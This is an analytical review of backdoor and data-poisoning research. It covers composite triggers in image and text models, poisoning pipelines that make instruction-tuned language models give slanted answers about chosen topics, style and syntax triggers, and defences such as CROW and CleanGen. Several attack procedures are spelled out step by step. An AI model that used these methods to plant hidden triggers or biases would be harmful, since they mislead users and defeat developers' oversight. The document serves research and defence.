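The paper reports an average attack success rate of 76.5%, but that figure averages percentages with detection scores. The four classification tasks alone average 85.5%. On COCO, the backdoored model's detection score was higher for the false objects (0.721) than for real ones (0.567), so the backdoor was at least as reliable as the model's normal detection.

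In the face experiment, the attack also worked when the two trigger faces were pasted into the background of a picture of somebody else. The model then identified the main person as the target 81.7% of the time. Requiring three or four trigger people instead of two lowered the success rate from 86.3% to 85.0% and 83.6%, respectively, so an attacker can make the condition much narrower with little loss.

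An attacker who starts from a trained model has to retrain several layers for the backdoor to succeed often. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 22.5% when only the last layer was retrained, 62.8% with the last three layers and 77.0% with the last five. Two scanners, ABS and Neural Cleanse, did not detect the backdoors, but the method in *The "Beatrix'' Resurrections* (2022) later flagged an aeroplane-and-car model.

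### How often both features occur by accident

Suppose one input in 50 has feature A and one in 100 has feature B. If the two are independent, the share with both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) = 1/50 × 1/100 = 1/5,000

Among 10,000 test pictures, about 200 would contain A, 100 would contain B and only two would contain both. A backdoor that required only A could lower clean accuracy by two percentage points, which a customer might notice. One that requires both can lower it by at most 0.02 points.

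But features in real scenes are seldom independent. With or without independence, P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B), where P(A | B) is the share of inputs with B that also have A. If every input with B also has A, the backdoor fires on one input in 100, or 50 times as often as the simple product predicts. If the features never occur together, it never fires by accident.

Two features that share a cause can appear together much more often than estimated. Let A be an open umbrella and B a pair of rubber boots, and suppose that both appear only when it rains, which it does in a tenth of all pictures. To match the overall frequencies, umbrellas must appear in one rainy picture in five and boots in one in ten. Even if the two are independent in the rain, one rainy picture in 50 contains both. That is one in 500 overall, ten times the first estimate. The failures also occur only in rainy weather, so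 a tester who photographs streets in dry weather will never see one, while a car driving through a wet city may encounter several within minutes.

Lin and colleagues chose their object-detection triggers by counting which objects occur together, so they favored common combinations. Each combination appeared in an average of 836 COCO training pictures, or about one in 140. That is 14 times the share of green cars in CIFAR-10. Common combinations give the attacker more natural pictures for training and activate the backdoor more often in use, but they also make testers more likely to find it by accident.

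These estimates assume that one feature alone never activates the backdoor. Even a low rate of false activation matters because inputs with one feature are much more common than inputs with both. In the independent case, 2.96% of inputs have exactly one of the two features. If the backdoor wrongly fires on 2% of those, it misfires on about one input in 1,700, three times the share of inputs that contain both features.

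### Whether somebody has to alter the input

Jagielski and colleagues compared composite triggers with their own attacks on subpopulations and objected that composite triggers require someone to modify the input when the model is in use. They describe the composite attack as adding something natural, such as certain faces, to a picture.

This accurately describes several of the experiments. The mixer also made the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign test pictures, and an unedited CIFAR-10 picture is unlikely to show both an aeroplane and a car because one object fills the frame. Lin and colleagues tested the face backdoor without the mixer, but they made those pictures in Photoshop. The attack worked on eight of nine pictures with only the trigger faces and on seven of nine with another person present. Two people could activate the backdoor without any editing by standing in front of the same camera,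 though they would probably have to arrange it.

The objection fails for object detection, where the researchers used unaltered pictures that already contained both objects, relabelling some for training and using others for testing. On COCO, the attack scored 0.769 for a person holding an umbrella overhead, 0.75 for a person walking a dog and 0.645 for a cake with a knife. For the umbrella, training on pictures from the mixer instead of natural ones gave a slightly lower score of 0.727. The backdoor was also activated by a few photographs the researchers took themselves of a person with an umbrella.

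The umbrella trigger is also more specific than the presence of two objects. The attacker defines it with four conditions on the boxes that mark the person and the umbrella:

1. The centre of the umbrella is above the top of the person's box.
2. The centre of the person lies between the left and right edges of the umbrella's box.
3. The two boxes overlap by more than 7%, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.
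4. The person's box is between 0.6 and 2.4 times as large as the umbrella's, so that the two are probably at a similar distance from the camera.

In one example picture, several people stand near an umbrella that nobody is holding overhead, and the model labels everything correctly. But one picture isn't enough to show how closely the model follows the four conditions. That would take many pictures that almost meet them, such as ones with a closed umbrella or a parasol over an empty chair.

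Whether a composite trigger works without editing therefore depends on the combination and the data. When the two features occur together naturally, the inputs that contain both form a subpopulation in Jagielski and colleagues' sense, and the filter function F(x) has two conditions. Their table comparing the attacks also lists composite backdoors as requiring the developer's training data, and that part of the comparison is correct for Lin and colleagues' attack.

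### From combined topics to combined words

The news classifier in Lin and colleagues' study responded to meaning rather than to any particular word. Its trigger was a text that began with world affairs and turned to sport. Most of the test texts joined two articles abruptly, so the model could have relied partly on the sudden break. But the researchers also wrote a few examples with smoother transitions, such as "by the way", and these triggered the backdoor too.

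Other attacks on language models combine words. If an attacker uses a single common word as a trigger, people can set it off by chance. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) addresses this with "logical triggers", which join words by "and", "or" or "xor" (one word or the other, but not both). For every poisoned sentence that contains both words of an "and" trigger, the attacker adds two clean sentences that each contain only one of them, to teach the model that one word is not enough to activate the backdoor.

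*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) spreads the trigger words over different parts of a prompt. Each prompt had an instruction, such as a request to identify the emotion in a sentence, and an input, the sentence itself. The backdoored model was meant to answer "joy" whenever the instruction contained "instantly" and the input contained "frankly". Splitting the words between the two parts alters each part less visibly than putting both words in one place. The attacker again supplies the model.

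With n trigger words, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to include some but not all of them. Two words therefore give two kinds of negative example, and three give six. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a robot-control attack that uses three artificial conditions and trains on all six partial combinations.

Huang and colleagues found that the two kinds of negative example were not enough, because the model also output "joy" when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, a combination absent from its training data. They added three more kinds, with both words in the instruction, both in the input, or the two words swapped. At a poisoning rate of 3%, which by convention counts only the wrongly labelled examples, the 16,000 training messages come with 480 of those and 2,400 correctly labelled negative examples.

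The false-trigger rate is how often a prompt with missing or misplaced trigger words wrongly gets the target answer. The table gives the attack success rate for each of three sizes of the LLaMA language model, followed by the highest false-trigger rate among seven arrangements of the trigger words.

| Poisoning rate | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 16.5% / 3.0% | 15.9% / 2.5% | 16.1% / 1.8% |
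| 1% | 28.1% / 16.7% | 70.0% / 24.4% | 50.8% / 39.4% |
| 3% | 100% / 2.1% | 89.9% / 3.6% | 96.5% / 2.9% |
| 5% | 98.3% / 0.7% | 99.97% / 1.5% | 50.3% / 0.9% |
| 10% | 99.9% / 1.7% | 98.2% / 2.7% | 100% / 1.2% |

A clean model already wrongly answers "joy" on 2% to 3% of these prompts, so false-trigger rates at that level are no evidence that part of the trigger activates the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 1%, however, part of the trigger clearly can activate it. The largest model gave the target answer to 39.4% of prompts that had only "frankly" in the input, compared with 50.8% for the full trigger. Huang and colleagues suggest that with so few examples the model learns the words but not the restriction.

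Huang and colleagues suggest that too much weight on the negative examples may have the opposite effect in another model, BLOOM-7B, whose attack success rate fell from 94.5% to 76.7% when the poisoning rate rose from 3% to 5%. They do not explain the largest LLaMA model's drop to 50.3% at the same poisoning rate, but they conclude that larger models need more poisoned examples. The results are too erratic to establish a trend across three models, but they show that an attacker can't count on a composite backdoor to work without testing it.

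Models were harder to teach to respond only to the full combination when the trigger combined text and images. The trigger was the word "perhaps" in a question together with a red patch in the centre of a picture. At a poisoning rate of 10%, attack success exceeded 92% and false-trigger rates stayed below 10%. In some runs with less poison, the word alone activated the backdoor more than 60% of the time, whereas the patch alone almost never did. A model may therefore treat a trigger that is meant to require both features as little more than a single-word trigger.

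The trigger words are ordinary, but the attack depends on the words themselves rather than their meaning, and Das and colleagues class it as syntactic. "Frankly" works in any sentence, and nothing in the method implies that "honestly" would work in its place. Huang and colleagues suggest a version closer to a semantic trigger, in which one condition is the language a translation user asks for. The backdoor would then affect only speakers of that language.

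The triggers that Zhang and Pei (2026) use against tool-using agents in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* are also sets of keywords, though they call them semantic. The keywords in each set tend to occur together in a field such as medicine or teaching. Requiring two or more keywords instead of one cut false activations on general queries from about 1% to at most 0.3%. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) comes closer to combining meanings. Its trigger is a set of scenarios spread over several rounds of a conversation, and the backdoor activates only once all of them have appeared, so a tester who tries each message in a separate conversation would miss it.

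### Finding red cars without examples of red cars

The same technique has a harmless use. A classifier trained on the label "car" can't pick out red cars, and its owner may have no labelled examples of them. Ghosh, Harikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Composite Concept Extraction through Backdooring*, teach it the combination from separate examples of cars and of red things:

1. Add a new label, "red car", to a trained classifier.
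2. Stamp a small coloured patch on pictures of red things that are not cars, such as strawberries, and label them "red car".
3. Stamp the same patch on cars that are not red and keep the label "car".
4. Continue training on these pictures together with ordinary ones.
5. To search a collection, stamp the patch on every car. The red ones should now get the new label.

Without the patch, the training data would contradict itself by giving the same strawberry two labels. The cars in step 3 are negative examples, from which the model learns that the patch alone does not make something a red car.

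Ghosh and colleagues used ten pictures of each kind for most of their tests and compared their backdoor method with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text that can match an image to a written description. They scored each method by AUROC, which for red cars measures how reliably the method ranks them above cars of other colours. Both methods scored 0.99 on this test. The backdoor method did much better than CLIP on horses seen from the front (0.79 against at most 0.48) and worse on men with blond hair (0.73 against 0.92).

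The paper calls its method better overall, but the averages across all 11 concepts are close, at 0.79 for the backdoor method and 0.76 and 0.78 for two ways of prompting CLIP. The backdoor method's clearer advantage is that it needs no captions. The classifier learned to respond to red cars without having seen any labelled as red cars, although half of the trigger, the patch, was artificial.

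## From 2020: names, topics and writing style as triggers in language models

An attacker who uses a single name as a trigger, instead of a combination of words, can rely on other people to type it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this in 2020 with a film-review classifier. Later researchers used writing styles and topics as triggers, and the target behaviour changed from a wrong label to a slanted answer.

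### A director's name in a film review

The attacker of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov plants the backdoor through the code that computes the loss. For each batch of reviews, the altered function works as follows:

1. It computes the ordinary loss ℓ_m from the reviews and their true labels.
2. It copies the reviews, overwrites a random part of each copy with "Ed Wood" and labels all the copies positive.
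3. It computes a second loss, ℓ_b, from the copies.
4. It returns α₀ℓ_m + α₁ℓ_b to the training program, which adjusts the model as usual.

If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at ordinary reviews. The right balance depends on the data and the model, and this attacker sees neither. His code therefore computes the coefficients during training, using an existing method called the multiple gradient descent algorithm. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which small changes to the model's weights raise that loss fastest. Let g_m and g_b be the gradients of the two losses. The method picks non-negative coefficients that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

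minimise ‖α₀g_m + α₁g_b‖²

Suppose the two gradients are perpendicular, g_m has length 1 and g_b has length 2. The squared length of the combined gradient is then α₀² + 4α₁², which is smallest at α₀ = 0.8 and α₁ = 0.2. With these coefficients, a small step against the combined gradient lowers both losses at the same rate, whereas with equal coefficients the backdoor loss would fall four times as fast as the ordinary one.

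The researchers compared computed and fixed coefficients on a model that reads two-digit numbers but adds or multiplies the digits when a trigger is present. Accuracy on ordinary numbers was 96.0% with computed coefficients and 94.5% with fixed ones, and accuracy on the backdoor tasks was also one to two points higher with computed coefficients.

The film-review model was trained on 10,000 reviews, and the backdoor lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews only from 91.4% to 91.3%. A clean model already labelled 53% of "Ed Wood" reviews positive, and most of those were presumably favourable. The backdoor's success rate was 98%, so if those 53% stayed positive, it flipped 45 of the other 47 in every hundred, or about 96%.

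Only a few test reviews originally mentioned Ed Wood, so the 98% probably comes mainly from reviews where a program had inserted his name. But the researchers also print two unaltered reviews that the backdoored model labelled positive, although both writers hated the film and mentioned Ed Wood as shorthand for bad film-making.

The extra computation slows training and uses more memory. Attacking only a tenth of the batches reduced this overhead considerably. A developer would notice the remaining overhead only if they knew the normal training time and memory use for the same hardware and settings.

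### Bible verses and subordinate clauses

A developer who suspects a particular name can search the training data for it. A way of writing is harder to search for. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used style as a trigger in classifiers of sentiment, hate speech and news topics. To rewrite sentences, they used STRAP, an existing program built in three steps:

1. A paraphrasing model rewords sentences from many styles into plain English, which produces pairs of plain and styled sentences.
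2. For each style, a second model learns to turn the plain version back into the styled one.
3. To restyle a new sentence, STRAP paraphrases it into plain English and then applies the model for the chosen style.

In the paper's example, "This is an infuriating film" becomes "How dreadful this movie is" in the style of the Bible.

The attacker chooses among five styles: Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics. For each style, he trains the model under attack to tell original sentences from restyled ones, then picks the style it classifies most accurately. He rewrites some training sentences in that style and gives them the target label. Because style is more abstract than a fixed word, he also adds a second loss that trains the model to identify the poisoned sentences, which requires him to control the training rather than only contribute data.

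Attack success exceeded 90% in almost all cases, even when the researchers used a defence. Without a defence, the attack did slightly worse than attacks that insert words or sentences. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) lists ONION among the defences that style triggers resist. ONION looks for individual words that make a text improbable, and a restyled sentence may not contain such words.

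Sentence structure can also be a trigger. In the *Hidden Killer* attack (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paraphrasing program rewrites sentences to fit a rare template, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate. "The plot is thin" could become "When you think about it, the plot is thin." Researchers still use this attack to test defences, as in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), where it poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class.

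*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) also uses style-transfer programs, on the grounds that inserted words distort a sentence's meaning and look odd. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) applies the approach to large language models. Style triggers may be less reliable, since *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes style and syntax triggers as less effective than word triggers.

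High success rates for style triggers need to be compared with results on a clean model, as with "Ed Wood". Qi, Chen and colleagues also attacked clean models by restyling each test sentence in several ways until one version fooled the classifier. They succeeded on 91% to 96% of the film-review sentences, 31% to 59% of the hate-speech examples and 58% to 90% of the news texts. A single restyled version would fool a clean model less often, but part of the backdoor's success may still come from errors that restyling causes by itself. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that restyling may also change the true label. For example, if a scathing sentence becomes mild verse, "positive" may be the correct label.

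The success rates also don't show how often ordinary text in the trigger style would activate the backdoor. STRAP generated both the poisoned training sentences and the test sentences, so the model may have learned patterns in STRAP's output rather than the style of the Bible. Testing on real Bible verses, and on poems and tweets written by people, would show which it learned.

How often a style backdoor fires depends on where the classifier is used. One triggered by the style of tweets would fire constantly on a social network but rarely on news articles. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that distinctive styles such as the Bible's may work better as triggers but are easier to spot as outliers in the training data, so an attacker may choose a moderately distinctive style.

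### From a topic to slanted answers

Chatbots go through instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on example requests with suitable responses. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned this stage. Their attacker chooses a set of requests X_t, such as all requests that involve discussing Joe Biden, and an instruction p, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The backdoored model M should behave as if users had typed p themselves:

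- M(x) = a response to x followed by p, if x is in X_t
- M(x) = a response to x, otherwise

The attacker only contributes data. He produces it in four steps:

1. ChatGPT writes varied requests on the topic, such as "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan."
2. The attacker appends p to each request, and a stronger "teacher" model answers it.
3. He deletes p and pairs the original request with the slanted answer.
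4. He gets these pairs into the developer's training data, for instance by publishing a dataset or working as an annotator.

The data never state the instruction or the topic. The model has to infer both from the difference between these answers and the rest.

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 52,000 examples. They replaced 520 of these, or 1%, with poisoned ones and had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of the model's answers to 200 new requests per topic. The table gives the share of answers with the sentiment the attacker wanted. "Told to slant" means the researchers openly added the instruction to slant answers.

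| Topic and direction | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, told to slant | Backdoored Alpaca | Teacher, told to slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 11% | 44.5% | 44% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 21% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 25.5% | 32% | 34% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93% | 98% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 93% | 97% | 97.5% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73% | 83.5% |

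The backdoored model followed the hidden instruction better than the clean model followed the explicit instruction, and in most cases nearly as well as the teacher. Even the teacher didn't slant every answer, because some requests, such as one asking which president Biden served under as vice president, can't be answered with a slant.

The paper's best-known result is that 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. The share was 26% with 26 examples and 44.5% with 520, which is consistent with this result. The 40% was measured on 200 requests and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so increasing the poisoned examples from 52 to 520 added little or nothing.

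The attack is less surprising than it seems from the 0.1% figure, because only seven of Alpaca's original examples mention Biden and the 52 poisoned ones outnumber them by about seven to one. Jagielski and colleagues call this ratio the poisoning rate within the subpopulation, and their main experiments used rates of only 1 and 2.

A test by Yan and colleagues supports this reading. They kept the poisoned examples at 0.5% of the data and added unslanted examples about Biden. The share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 29% with half as many unslanted examples as poisoned ones, to 21.5% with equal numbers, and to 13% with twice as many. A developer could add such examples as a defence, but would have to guess which topics an attacker might choose.

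The backdoor affected related topics only slightly. When the trigger topic was Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%. The largest spillover occurred when the trigger topic was OpenAI, with negative answers about its competitor DeepMind rising from 6.2% to 11.5%. Even without a known attack, the clean model already answered negatively on 35.5% of requests about Donald Trump.

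GPT-4 rated the quality of answers about Biden at 5.3 on a ten-point scale, down from 7.3, while the score on general requests barely changed. A tester who rated answers topic by topic could notice this drop, but someone reading a single answer might miss the bias, which Yan and colleagues found hard to identify without checking other sources.

Larger models were no less vulnerable. When training adjusted only a small number of added weights, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33% in a 7-billion-parameter model to 40.5% in one with 65 billion, and the share about abortion rose from 16% to 28%. The trigger can also be a kind of task. When Yan and colleagues used requests for Python code as the trigger, the model inserted a harmless marker line into 39.6% of its Python programs and 3% of its Java programs.

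One defence used ChatGPT to rate every training example and discarded those with low scores. Slanted answers tend to score low because they don't match the request, which no longer contains the instruction that produced them. Filtering reduced the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.15% for negative answers about Biden and to 0.03% for negative answers about OpenAI, and the backdoors lost their effect.

But the filter also discarded more than 80% of the whole training set. For positive answers about Biden, the poisoning rate rose to 1.14% because the filter removed poisoned examples slightly less often than clean ones. Praise probably looks normal to a rater when most clean answers about Biden are already favourable.

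Asking for unbiased answers in every prompt barely reduced slanted answers from Alpaca. It worked better on a backdoored GPT-3.5, where the share of negative answers about Biden fell from 29% to 12%, but that was still well above the 0.5% from a clean GPT-3.5.

### When the model's builder is the attacker

Since a malicious builder does not need to keep the poisoning rate low, Das and colleagues tried rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. They ran more than 1,000 evaluations on the same three topics, mostly with Llama-2-7b-chat. They used GPT-5-nano to rate the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the clean model scored 0.13.

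They compared five attacks. Two use token triggers, which the attacker adds to questions about the topic:

- CBA is Huang and colleagues' attack, with trigger words spread over the prompt.
- EmbedX computes an artificial trigger inside the model and then makes ordinary words act like it.

With the other three, the topic itself is the trigger:

- VPI is Yan and colleagues' pipeline, with GPT-4 writing the slanted answers.
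- SFT trains the model on slanted answers that the same model wrote before the attack.
- DPO shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the slanted one to its normal one.

Das and colleagues also measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which the clean model scored 46%. They then applied two defences, CROW and CleanGen. The table shows the results for negative bias, averaged over topics and poisoning rates. Each cell gives the values before any defence, after CROW and after CleanGen, in that order.

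| Attack | Trigger | Negativity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.21 / 0.15 / 0.14 | 44% / 40% / 46% |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 / 0.19 / 0.13 | 43% / 38% / 45% |
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 / 0.39 / 0.14 | 46% / 40% / 46% |
| SFT | Topic | 0.21 / 0.12 / 0.14 | 43% / 32% / 46–47% |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 / 0.16 / 0.13 | 36% / 29% / 46% |

The paper concludes that topic triggers are generally better at planting negative bias. It suggests that a token trigger mainly changes the weights tied to particular words, whereas a topic trigger changes the model more broadly. But most of the evidence for this advantage comes from VPI, which used training answers from a stronger model. SFT did no better than the token attacks (on a 13-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.21 and CBA 0.22), and it had very little effect on the model at poisoning rates below 100%. The quality of the slanted answers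 may therefore matter more than the kind of trigger.

DPO's average is also misleading. Its highest score, 0.61 for answers about Biden, came from a model that scored 21% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The attack had damaged the model, so few people would want to use it.

The builder can also append the slanted answer to a normal one, hoping that a defence can't remove the slanted answer without harming the normal one. This raised VPI's average negativity from 0.37 to 0.48, mostly through its answers about abortion, but it didn't help the other attacks plant negative bias.

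At a poisoning rate of 100%, the training data contain no ordinary requests from which the model could learn to stay neutral on other topics. MMLU can't show whether the model stays neutral, because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still write slanted essays on many subjects. Yan and colleagues' tests on related topics would be a better check.

### Why praise is harder to plant than criticism

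None of the attacks made the answers much more positive. The best average for any topic was 0.10, which was 0.03 below the clean model's score. Yan and colleagues had explained a similar result by saying that the clean model's answers were already positive, which left little room for an increase.

Das and colleagues agree but propose a second cause, that positive answers are harder to learn. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The clean model's perplexity was higher on the positive training answers than on the negative ones for all three topics: 6.1 against 5.6 for abortion, 7.2 against 5.4 for Biden and 7.5 against 6.0 for OpenAI. Training therefore has to change the model more before it produces the positive answers.

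Yan and colleagues' results for abortion fit the first explanation better. Only 35.5% of the clean model's answers were positive, which left room for more, and the positive attack added 37.5 points. The negative attack added only 22. This shows that praise isn't always harder to plant than criticism, but it doesn't refute the second explanation, because Yan and colleagues used a different model and measure.

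### What CROW and CleanGen cost

CROW works on the suspect model alone. As a model processes a text, each layer passes on an updated internal representation. CROW is based on the observation that these representations change smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs and fluctuate on triggered ones. It retrains the model to make the changes smoother, without needing to know the trigger.

It weakened both token attacks but left VPI's negative bias intact. VPI's use of a topic as its trigger does not alone explain this, since CROW reduced SFT's result on questions about OpenAI from 0.58 to 0.10, even with all the training data poisoned.

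CROW also lowered MMLU scores by 4 to 11 points. Das and colleagues suggest that scores fell most with SFT and DPO because the weights that CROW changes also supported general ability. The paper's 46% baseline appears to come from a clean model without CROW, so the defence might also lower a clean model's score. In some models with a positive backdoor, CROW overcorrected, making the answers more negative than the clean model's.

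CleanGen needs a second model that the user trusts. As the suspect model generates text, CleanGen compares each word's probability under the two models. If a word is far more probable under the suspect model, CleanGen replaces it with the trusted model's choice. This brought all five attacks back to about 0.13 or 0.14 with no clear loss on MMLU. The paper's summary row gives about 24% for SFT and DPO, but its individual results range from 44% to 48%. The user has to keep both models in memory, which doubles the computational overhead.

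The test was also as easy as possible for CleanGen, because the trusted model was the clean original that the researchers had modified to make the backdoored ones. A user who had that original could use it instead. In practice, the trusted model would more likely be older, smaller or trained on different data, and its predictions might differ from those of a model without a backdoor on many words.

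### Planted triggers and existing attention heads

Defences such as CROW are based on the assumption that a backdoor causes unusual activity inside the model. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied three models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during the first stage of training. A sequence of three Latin words makes each model switch from English to French or German.

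The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To find the heads that matter for the trigger, they gave the model an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. They measured the effect on y, the first piece of a French or German continuation:

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, with the replaced head) − log p(y | fake trigger)

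A large Δ means the head carries information about the trigger. The same method, applied to passages without a trigger, identified the heads that normally encode the output language by comparing English passages with passages in another language.

They then took the top ten heads of each kind and computed the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. For two random lists, the expected index is below 0.01. The trigger therefore works partly through heads that the model already uses to choose its language, so a defence that looks only for unusual activity may miss it.

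Switching off the shared heads isn't an easy remedy. For German, it made the model worse at predicting German text, whether or not the trigger was present. For French, it had no significant effect in the two larger models, perhaps because they had trained on so much French that they default to it.

These triggers are artificial strings, and the models had already learned the target behaviour. The shared heads encode the output language, so the overlap doesn't show how a model would recognise a natural trigger such as a politician's name. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing heads or need new ones.

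## From 2022: triggers that nobody planted

A backdoor depends on a feature that predicts a label in the training data. An attacker can create this correlation with false labels, but it can also arise when people collect ordinary photographs. Suppose a collection of animal pictures contains 2,000 deer with antlers and no other animal with antlers. A model can lower its loss by learning that antlers mean "deer", and no picture in the collection contradicts that rule.

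The antlers become an unintended trigger if the model also labels a horse wearing them "deer". Ordinary data often lack the negative examples that attackers add for composite backdoors, so they don't show how much weight the model should give the antlers relative to the horse's shape. A developer could add correctly labelled images of horses with fake antlers, but would have to anticipate the problem first.

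Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give two examples from standard image collections. Adding antlers to pictures from other classes makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to classify them as "deer", a finding they take from earlier research. Adding a tennis ball can make an ImageNet model label the picture "tennis ball". That label isn't clearly wrong, since the altered picture does contain a tennis ball and ImageNet allows only one label per picture. The antlers are the better example, because a horse with antlers is still a horse. Wenger and colleagues searched photo collections for usable triggers and found that such correlations are common.

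### 315 weaknesses in 56 downloaded models

Tao and colleagues measured how often clean models have weaknesses that work like planted backdoors. In their definition, a model has a backdoor vulnerability if someone can find a transformation T that meets four conditions:

- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- It gives the attacker's label to inputs altered by T.
- The same T works on most inputs from the class or classes under attack.
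- A person would still give the altered input its original label.

None of the conditions concerns who trained the model or why. The fourth condition cannot be computed, so the researchers instead limit how far T may move an input under a chosen distance measure. They sort the weaknesses by that measure, which gives four classes for images. For text, they use three classes, based on whether the trigger changes characters, words or sentence structure.

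To find a trigger, they choose a general form for T with adjustable numbers θ, and a program looks for the values that minimise the average of

L(f(T_θ(x)), t) + λk(d/β)^b

The first term is small when the model f gives the altered input the target label t. In the second term, d is the distance between the original and altered inputs, and β is the limit on that distance. Because b is greater than 1, the penalty grows steeply near the limit. λ and k set the penalty's weight. Most searches needed only 100 images for a CIFAR-10 model or 300 for an ImageNet model.

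Tao and colleagues downloaded 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse software. They found 315 weaknesses, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 weaknesses, all of them patches, the kind of trigger those scanners look for. The table gives success rates for the best trigger found for each of 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, averaged over the models.

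| What the search limits | Kind of trigger and average success |
|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | Fixed patch 88%; patch that varies with the picture 84% or 58%, depending on the method; half of another picture 99.95% |
| Total change over all pixels | Faint hidden signal 96%; slight warping 32% |
| Largest change to any pixel | Blended pattern 86%; reflection 80%; stripes 69% |
| Change in style or other abstract features | Photo filter 68%; "sunrise" style 90% |

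Tao and colleagues counted a trigger only if it was no larger than a planted one of the same kind. For the composite trigger, this limit allowed the program to replace half of the picture, so the near-perfect score is unsurprising, as they acknowledge. Such a large change is also hard to reconcile with their fourth condition, since a person shown half a dog and half an aeroplane might well change the label too.

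Their clearest measured case is a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet. A patch about 22 pixels wide, covering roughly 1% of the picture, made the network give the same wrong label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. The planted patch they used for comparison was about five times as large. A program computed the smaller patch's pixels. The patch doesn't match any feature of the world that people could name, and a photograph is unlikely to contain it by chance. The same is true of most of the 315 triggers. They resemble the computed patches that fool untampered models more than they resemble sunglasses or green cars.

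Some of the text triggers are ordinary words. Adding "tomatoes" flipped the classification of about 90% of the test reviews in two collections of film reviews, and the printed example changes from positive to negative. This may be because people mention scores from the review site Rotten Tomatoes more often when they dislike a film, but that is a guess. The program inserted the word at specified positions, even in the middle of unrelated sentences, so the test doesn't show how the model treats reviews where the word occurs naturally, such as a favourable review of a film about farming.

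The researchers also tried a fixed change to the frequencies that make up an image, a kind of trigger that none of the 20 planted attacks in their study had used. It succeeded on an average of 89% of inputs across 20 models, so their catalogue of weaknesses is probably incomplete.

### Evidence that the dataset is a cause

These weaknesses don't seem to come from accidents in one training run, because triggers computed for some models also work on others. Tao and colleagues computed four triggers, each designed to work on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, and tested them on five other networks trained on the same images. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time. The weakest, a change of style aimed at all classes, succeeded about half the time on three of the networks, compared with 10% for random guessing. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned the same superficial patterns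 from the dataset.

They then retrained one network with different settings. Smaller training batches lowered success rates by around 20%, but the triggers still worked at least about half the time. Triggers computed on two networks from one design family usually worked better on other networks in that family than on networks outside it.

These results make the dataset a likely cause, but every network in the comparison was trained on CIFAR-10. A more direct test would be to train the same network on a different dataset with the same ten kinds of object and check whether the triggers stop working. Until someone does this, we can't rule out that the triggers come partly from properties that image networks share in general.

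Methods for removing planted backdoors mostly failed against unintended triggers. Fine-pruning, for example, deletes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, but these triggers use patterns the model learned from clean data. Retraining the model on triggers computed during training worked better. It cut the success rate of patch triggers on one CIFAR-10 network from 95% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers that replace half of the picture still worked every time.

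### DeepSeek-R1 and the customer in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) describes a possible unintended trigger in DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. According to the report, the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, even though these subjects were irrelevant to the task.

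The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 trigger configurations. Each configuration completed the sentence "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", for example with "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each of the 6,050 combinations to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. They ran the published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the answers. Another language model rated how vulnerable each piece of code was. On 85 answers that a person also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

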